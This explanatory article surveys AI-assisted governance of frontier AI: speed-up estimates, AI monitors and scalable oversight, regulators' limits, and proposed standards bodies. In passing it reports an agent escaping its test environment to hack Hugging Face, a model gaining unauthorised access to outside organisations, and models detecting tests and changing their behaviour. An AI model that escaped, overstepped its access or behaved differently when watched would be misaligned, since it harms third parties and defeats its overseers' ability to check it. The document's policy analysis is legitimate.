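# AI-Assisted Governance of the AI Transition: New Institutions, AI Overseers and Their Risks

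## What governing the AI transition involves

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do much of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. Governing it means deciding what AI developers may build and release, making sure they comply, and revising the rules when they prove wrong. Legislatures, regulators and courts do some of this work, and the developers' own safety staff do much of the rest. AI-assisted governance is the use of AI systems for tasks such as gathering evidence, testing models, drafting rules, supervising firms and checking compliance. The main companies involved are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models of their time, known as frontier models.

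Progress at these companies has sped up, and AI itself seems to be much of the cause. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI, but this number is very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's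 AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported.

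Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes this reading, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research. METR acknowledges that its index may overstate the real gain for the same reason. It also hasn't found full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. Even without it, rules could fall behind the technology. Infobae gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. In the year an agency takes to write a rule, AI would advance as much as it used to in nearly sixteen months at the low end of that range, or three years at the high end.

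### Five steps and one case

Governing the AI transition involves five steps: observing what a developer is building, assessing how dangerous it is, deciding what to do, enforcing the decision, and correcting it if it proves mistaken. For example, a developer might train a new model that, in tests before release, finds serious flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them. In a similar real case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI has limited the model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

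Observation depends on access, and companies still decide what access outside evaluators such as METR get, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had ten business days of access through an API (the interface through which outside software calls a model), ran five tasks, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. Those tests concerned the model's effect on AI research and could easily have missed an ability to break into browsers. The 11-week study went much deeper, yet Anthropic turned down a few of METR's data requests and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic has since offered six METR staff "employee-like" access, which would make them embedded evaluators, meaning outside examiners who work inside a frontier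 developer with access to its models, code and staff.

Assessment turns test results into a judgement about danger. Assessors must decide, for example, whether a new model lets an unskilled attacker do something he couldn't do before or only saves an expert some time. Competent people can disagree about the same evidence. Anthropic argued in a risk report of February 2026 that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low; METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. In a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

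Tests of AI ability also become obsolete quickly. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that models now reach the top scores within months on evaluations that designers expected to stay hard for years. A measure can also mislead before models reach its maximum. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An official who treats every tenfold increase as the same gain in ability will overestimate or underestimate the danger.

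Somebody then has to decide whether to allow, restrict, delay or forbid the release of the model in the example, and test results alone can't settle the choice. The skill that helps a criminal break into a browser also helps the browser's maker repair it, so the decision depends on how much harm to accept in exchange for how much protection, and on who bears the harm. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI chose a restricted release. A regulator making the same choice would have to say what qualifies a customer for approval and defend the answer to the customers it turned away.

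The restriction needs enforcement to hold against people who want to get round it. Someone must verify customers, watch for attacks on systems that the customer doesn't own, guard the model file against theft, and penalise a developer that neglects any of this. There is far more of this work than human staff could handle. Anthropic runs a monitor that checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect. IT之家 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, of which the monitor blocked about one in 47,000.

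A plan needs a way to correct earlier decisions, though this is the easiest step to leave out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces how the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose over six weeks, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in that for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 once METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. An official who had set limits based on the first figure would need a date for reviewing them and a way to withdraw access already granted. Withdrawal would be impossible if the developer had published the model file for anyone to download.

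### Tool, delegate, holder of authority

An AI system can take one of three roles in each of these steps, each with more power than the last. As a tool, it informs an official, who decides. As a delegate, it decides a bounded question itself, and people review its answers and can overturn them. As a holder of authority, it makes final decisions. Delegation here means giving an AI system the power to settle a question, so it covers only the last two roles. The table applies the three roles to the model that writes attacks on software.

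| Step | Tool | Delegate | Holder of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Summarises test logs for an examiner, who chooses what to follow up | Chooses which logs the examiner reads; the examiner samples the rest | Determines what the developer must hand over, with no appeal to a person |
| Assess | Drafts an estimate of how much the model would help an attacker | Assigns a danger rating that holds unless an official overturns it | Fixes the rating for good |
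| Decide | Sets out the options and their likely effects | Approves or refuses single customers by criteria that officials wrote | Rules on whether the developer may release the model |
| Enforce | Points an inspector to suspicious use | Suspends an account until a person has reviewed the case | Shuts the model down or fines the developer |
| Correct | Lists new evidence against the original decision | Tightens or loosens the limits within a range that officials set | Rules on whether its own earlier decision was mistaken |

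The columns are harder to keep apart in practice. Besides the monitor that blocks actions, Anthropic has one that reviews them afterwards. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. The monitor serves as a tool by drawing people's attention to those 50, but it also does a delegate's job, because its ranking determines that no person looks at the other 99,950. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a serious case ranks below the top 50. To find out, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the rest.

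A delegate can also gradually gain authority without anyone choosing to give it. Officials may keep the right to overturn an AI system's ratings but have no time to use it. Software development already faces this pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. When review is the slowest part of a process, the easiest way to speed the process up is to review less. Handover, the open transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems, is a separate matter and is still disputed. Mowshowitz follows that dispute in *AI #196* under the name "Handoverism".

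### Why the helper needs checking too

Alignment matters in every one of these roles. It is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers, users or the public intend. Those groups can want different things, so a monitor might be well aligned with the developer that trained it and badly aligned with the public that relies on it. The harm a misaligned system can do also depends on its role. Bad advice from a tool does harm only if an official acts on it, whereas a bad ruling from a system that holds authority takes effect as soon as it is made.

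People could test for misalignment by checking the system's work, but often they can't check it. Suppose the model in the example has written an attack thousands of lines long, and the examiner has only an afternoon to check it. In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Here the examiner would give the code to an AI overseer, a second AI system that monitors, tests or grades the first. The overseer picks out the forty lines that do the damage and explains them, and the examiner checks the explanation. The method rests on the hope that confirming a specific criticism is much easier than finding it.

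The AI systems that could help with oversight are of the same kind as the systems that need it. If the examiner has reason to doubt the developer's model, the AI overseer deserves some of the same doubt, since it probably came out of similar training, perhaps at the same company. A third system could check the overseer, but it would need checking too. The examiner turned to AI because a person couldn't do the checking alone, so handing the job back to a person doesn't solve the problem.

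Anthropic's 26% figure is a small working example. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated it. Claude therefore produced the best public figure for how much of Anthropic's research it leads. The figure may well be right, but if Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own part in a piece of work, the grader could easily share that tendency. Checking the grades against human judgement would be the obvious way to find out.

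Present systems are also weakest at the part of oversight that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed ones useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported; models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 29% of tasks that involved building the environments in which the company trains and evaluates models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Monitoring a training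 run for faults differs greatly from monitoring a model for deceit, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AI is ready to help with observing sooner than with assessing.

### Where the idea came from

Early proponents of AI-assisted governance thought that AI could help improve the institutions that govern it. *AI For Institutions*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a two-day workshop in Oxford that CIP held with the Cooperative AI Foundation. About 25 people from organisations such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Harvard and the think tank Demos discussed whether AI could help people design better institutions. Their ideas included platforms that help people with opposed views deliberate, programs that search for new redistribution policies or company structures, and simulations of how people would respond to them. The organisers hoped for a "virtuous loop" in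 which better institutions would then govern AI better. But flawed AI could also weaken the institution that should have caught the flaw, and the organisers asked whether people could first test such systems where less was at stake.

*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, written by Ozzie Gooen for the effective altruism community, defines AI-assisted governance as improvements in governance that use AI, especially large language models. These range from monitoring politicians and executives for misconduct to helping organisations negotiate with each other. Gooen acknowledges that AI overseers would need overseeing too, but argues that human hierarchies have the same problem, since nobody has settled who oversees the people at the top. He adds that few leaders would agree to constant surveillance, whereas engineers can build AI systems to be inspected constantly. He would begin with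 weak, heavily restricted systems that flag misconduct and have no executive powers, and extend their functions as confidence grows, partly because he expects human and AI weaknesses to complement each other.

Gooen imagines standards such as 99.99% reliability in never taking a bribe or deceiving anyone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, which is feasible for software but not for a board of directors. However, the trials are only informative if they resemble what a determined briber would try, which is hard to know in advance. Gooen also suggests that sensitive actions should need both human and AI authorisation. This would make the AI system more than a tool, because it could block a decision by withholding authorisation.

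In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, offers three reasons for thinking that AI can help at least somewhat. Companies already use it for safety work, such as watching for abuse of their products. It could also improve human decisions by advising officials, simulating the effects of a policy or mediating between parties that won't show each other their confidential information. The third reason, which bears directly on the circularity of using AI to oversee AI, is that training an AI system costs far more than running it. By the time a developer has trained the first model of a new generation, it can therefore run vast numbers of copies of older models to look for signs of danger in the new one. It can also let an older model work on one narrow question for much longer than usual. People have had time to get to know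 the older models, and using many copies or giving them more time makes up for some of what they lack in ability.

Brundage adds the condition that a sizeable share of the world's computing power must go to this purpose, and he doesn't claim that it will. The pace of development also matters. If progress doubles in speed but developers keep releasing models at the same intervals, each new model will be further ahead of the older ones that have to check it.

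## Whether existing institutions can keep pace

An institution governing the AI transition may act too slowly, have too few people who understand the technology, know too little about what developers are doing, or lack the legal power to act on what it knows. These problems need different remedies. For example, more money would help an agency hire experts, but it wouldn't give the agency the legal power to stop a release.

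### Speed

A government is too slow if its decisions take effect only after developers have moved on to much more powerful systems. US agencies are especially slow when they write formal rules, because they must publish a proposal, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the national limit on fine particle air pollution (PM2.5). To change that one number, officials spent three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

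AI could change a great deal in three years. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites METR's older estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, task length would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If AI could complete one-hour tasks when the agency began, it would be able to complete 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, by the time the agency finished. At the older rate, the increase would be about 35-fold.

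The measure behind this comparison covers mostly tidy tasks, so a 512-fold increase doesn't make a model 512 times as dangerous, and nobody knows whether the trend will last three years. A rule about AI also doesn't have to contain a number that goes out of date. For example, a rule requiring developers to let outside examiners test every new model before release would still apply after three years.

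Governments also have faster instruments than formal rules. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the government's own testers seem to have examined the model only days before it went offline, and their results seem to have counted for little in the decision. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

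The air-pollution example understates how long government takes, because the three years don't include the time legislators took to give the agency its powers. Laws can also delay enforcement. The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. At one doubling every four months, that year allows an eightfold increase.

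### Expertise and the capability-accountability trap

An agency lacks expertise if it has to rely on a developer to judge that developer's safety claims. Hiring experts solves that problem but creates another, which Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need experts to manage complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public can't easily follow the experts' work, so they can't tell whether the experts are acting in the public interest. Simplifying the agency would make it easier to check but worse at its job.

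Long before AI, governments relied on experts whose work they could not fully assess. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, an expert body to regulate the railways, because judges and legislators could not handle railway rates quickly or competently enough. Courts then had to supervise work that they only partly understood. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case that depended on technical questions about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

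Courts increasingly checked whether the agency had kept a record, given its reasons and answered objections, instead of judging whether its decision was right. Caputo thinks each requirement is defensible alone, but that together they favour whoever can afford to use them. A construction company ready to sue over a pollution rule has more influence on it than the children with asthma who will breathe the air. Agencies then write longer explanations to survive the lawsuits, which slows the agencies down without making them easier to understand.

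Caputo reads several recent Supreme Court rulings as attempts to restore accountability by moving decisions to people the public can identify. The table applies four of these rulings to the earlier example of a model that writes working attacks on widely used software.

| Ruling | What the Court decided | What it could mean for an agency that wants to restrict the model |
|---|---|---|
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | An agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle questions of great economic or political importance | A general law on product safety probably wouldn't be enough |
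| *Loper Bright* (2024) | Judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means | A judge would decide whether the law covers AI models at all |
| *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) | Defendants have a right to a jury when the financial regulator seeks civil penalties | The agency might have to go to a federal court to fine the developer |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | The president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause | The president could dismiss the officials who ordered the restriction |

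In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from dismissal. Only the Federal Reserve keeps that protection. The majority argued that when officials use power badly, the public should know whom to blame and whom to fire. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but pointed out that the agencies' powers still exist and now belong to the president, and that elections can't be the only check on those powers.

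Caputo agrees with the Court that agencies have become too hard to oversee, but disagrees with its solution. *Slaughter* makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision but doesn't make the reasons for it easier to understand, and giving technical questions to judges doesn't make them less technical. He would rather use AI, under new legal safeguards, to make agencies' reasoning easier to check.

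Other scholars attribute the rulings to the Court's hostility to agencies, and Caputo accepts that partisanship may play a part. But he notes that the same Court sided with agencies in two cases in 2025, one of which cut the burden of environmental reviews. Whatever the Court's motive, Congress could probably no longer stop the president from dismissing an AI regulator's leaders at will.

### CAISSI's record

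The US government already has experts on frontier models at its AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the Commerce Department. The centre began under President Biden and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. Transformer reports that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

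In May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff could see what the models could do.

However, CAISI is very small. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, says it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests frontier models. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons put UK AISI's budget between $80 million and $90 million.

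CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also served as its acting director.

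Meanwhile, the centre's work disappeared from public view. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website on the testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress started asking why. Testing continued, according to Transformer's sources. Officials may therefore know as much as before, but outsiders can no longer check the findings.

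In October the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials to work under Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that a White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally.

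Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being close to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and money. Without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

UK AISI can't give orders to developers either, but it seems to have more influence. One of its leaders, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI could have reported weaknesses privately, so this is only weak evidence about the quality of its work. But its record suggests that the US lacks money and standing for its experts more than it lacks experts.

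### Information

A government lacks information if it depends on developers to say what they are building and what has gone wrong. Nagar and Eaves think the technical information reaching many governments is months or even years behind the frontier. CAISI's agreements give it early access, but they are voluntary. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law provides a way to verify that developers follow their own plans, as the policy writer Dean Ball observed in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026).

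Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews reported that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, but Constantin could not confirm this.

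Even complete disclosure may not be enough for oversight. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate the system. Any statistician could check a simple sentencing tool if its formula were published. But recent frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so an examiner with the model file and the training logs still can't be sure how the model behaves outside tests.

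Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test may confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way. More disclosure would therefore help with what developers withhold, but developers themselves don't know some of the missing information.

### Legal authority

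CAISSI can find dangers but lacks the authority to do more than advise, since no law obliges developers or other parts of the government to act on its findings. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The other members he named run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology programmes and the federal personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI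 and the role government should play.

STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and what agencies could do about them with their existing powers. This review could help with both information and authority, but Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* points out that the administration isn't presenting the group as a regulator. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, worries that intelligence and defence officials will treat model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

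The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

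The Office began to use these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. In some requests, the Office asked makers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of the models. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. A request for information is only a first step and doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

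Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's hacks, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge that reading in court. If they won, the Office would have little power over a model until its developer released it, however much damage it did during testing.

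In the US, Congress would have to create comparable powers. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, counts at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November 2026 elections. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

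Wiblin sees four ways to make progress despite the veto:

- Congress could pass measures popular enough in both parties to survive a veto. He suggests requiring companies to protect their model files from theft and tightening controls on chip exports to China, and perhaps protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents.
- It could attach provisions, such as proper funding for CAISSI, to budget and defence bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign.
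- Senators could reject or delay nominees for senior posts that involve AI.
- Committees could question company staff under oath about the models they are training and the safety tests they haven't published.

Hearings would be the quickest way to help fill the information gap, because they need no new law. Wiblin doubts that all four together would be enough. He thinks safety requires a slowdown, and he sees no majority large enough to impose one over a veto.

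A more modest bill from the outgoing Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. This would make the centre harder to sideline or abolish, but the bill probably couldn't protect the director from dismissal after *Slaughter*.

### The case for caution about new institutions

Much of this record also supports a more favourable view of existing institutions. CAISI tested dozens of models on a tiny budget, and the AI Office sent its first requests less than a month after it gained the power to enforce them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the AI Act can keep pace because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and a panel of 60 scientific experts advises the Commission. The outcome of the dispute over testing will show whether the rules do cover the whole life cycle.

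Regulators of particular industries can also argue that their frameworks already cover AI. Britain's financial regulator asked its Mills Review whether its own framework does. In medicine, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Rost rates the agency "strong" on accountability because it publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can recall a product. The FDA has also devised a procedure for devices that change after approval, a problem that makes ordinary rules go out of date.

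These are one author's ratings, and most of the devices are narrow systems that FDA reviewers can still assess. The agency had not authorised any devices that use generative AI. Its success is therefore good evidence that existing regulators can handle AI within their own fields, but weaker evidence that anyone can handle frontier models in the same way.

New bodies also bring dangers. If Congress gave an agency the power to block releases, a president could keep dismissing its leaders until it blocked a company he disliked or approved one he favoured. If Transformer is right about why Burns was removed, hostility to one company has already affected who runs a testing centre, even though the centre has no power to block releases.

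Ball worries more about officials' competence than about abuse. He argued in February that officials could not yet design good standards for frontier developers and that trying would probably make safety and security worse. His reasons were that nobody knew what the best safeguards were and that more advanced AI would soon change what was technically possible and desirable. He preferred to let developers write their own safety plans and have private auditors check compliance, much as accountants check company finances under public supervision. The summer's hacks weakened the case for trusting developers, but it doesn't follow that officials could have written a standard that would have prevented them.

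In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation and Transformer's main funder, responds to the same uncertainty by arguing for institutions that can adapt. He recalls that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers wanted developers to include alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can also teach models to evade safeguards. A law requiring its inclusion would now be doing harm.

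Watney therefore wants institutions that notice when the facts change, have the authority and staff to respond, and keep their mistakes reversible. He regards a well-funded CAISSI as an obvious start. He also wants people to draft legislation in advance, because policy tends to change in bursts after a shock. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the US created both NASA and the defence research agency DARPA. Yet he admits that governments had about 25 years to build institutions for nuclear weapons and will probably have far less for AI.

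Officials at an adaptive agency need the discretion to change a test or a limit without three years of comments. That discretion is hard to reconcile with the recent Supreme Court rulings, and it gives a president who controls the agency more power to misuse. Watney proposes winning enough support in both parties that each new administration revises the institutions it inherits instead of dismantling them. By that standard, CAISI is a partial success. It began under Biden and has survived into Trump's second term, though with a new name, no permanent director and no published reports.

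## New bodies proposed to test, audit and slow frontier AI

In the second half of 2026, company leaders and the White House proposed several ways for outsiders to check frontier developers. State legislators had already drafted others. Some designs would have one national body test every frontier model. Others would place examiners inside each company or let developers hire state-licensed private auditors. The designs can be compared by who pays for the checking, who appoints the examiners, what the examiners may see, what they may publish, and who can stop a release or a training run.

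### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a single national body in July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and the law obliges brokers who deal with the public to join. His own plan has six steps:

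1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. Any model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the model file. Weaker models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily give the body each new model up to 30 days before release.
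3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and looks for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. It replaces outdated tests regularly, perhaps every three months. It writes the first tests in consultation with the developers, and later builds its own and keeps them secret.
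5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", the US makes passing them a condition for deploying a frontier model there.
6. Developers work with the body on serious flaws that come to light after release. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown among them.

Secrecy matters in the fourth step because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, which raises the score without making the model safer.

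The fifth step would change the most, because until then the body couldn't stop a release. It would resemble a better-funded CAISI, as the government's testing centre was then called. Hassabis writes that compulsory testing "could quickly follow", but he doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Developers would pay most of the body's costs and have seats on its board, and one whose model was about to fail the tests might claim they weren't ready.

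Hassabis wants industry funding for the body because it would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would fill the other seats. Neither the essay nor the interview makes clear who would choose the independent members or whether the body would publish its results.

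A month of testing would be a clear improvement for a model that writes attacks on widely used software. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and the full 30 days would roughly double that. Before the test began, however, the developer would still decide what the model could do inside the company.

The thresholds could also lead developers to keep their models' scores just below the line. Hassabis expects developers to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. That may be true while the tests are voluntary, but developers might avoid the label once it brings a delay and a chance of failing. The body would then have to check whether a model was scoring below its true ability, which is harder than reading its score.

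The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the plan "thoughtful" and that Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already asked for something stronger. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow. The Decoder reported that he wanted qualified third parties to test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, could then block a model or pull it from the market.

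The two plans differ mainly on when the power to block a release begins. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Amodei's agency would have it from the first day, whereas Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews. If the early tests are poor, Amodei's agency would hold back some harmless models, while Hassabis's body would let some dangerous ones through as it improves its tests. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the next few models are and how far one trusts the government that runs the agency.

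### From federal oversight to the companies' own authority

Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026, and the Trump administration seemed interested at first. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, according to reporting by The Information relayed in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

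On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

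According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' voluntary promises mean in practice, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and support the outside organisations that test models before release. The organisers disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some think it should, because CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

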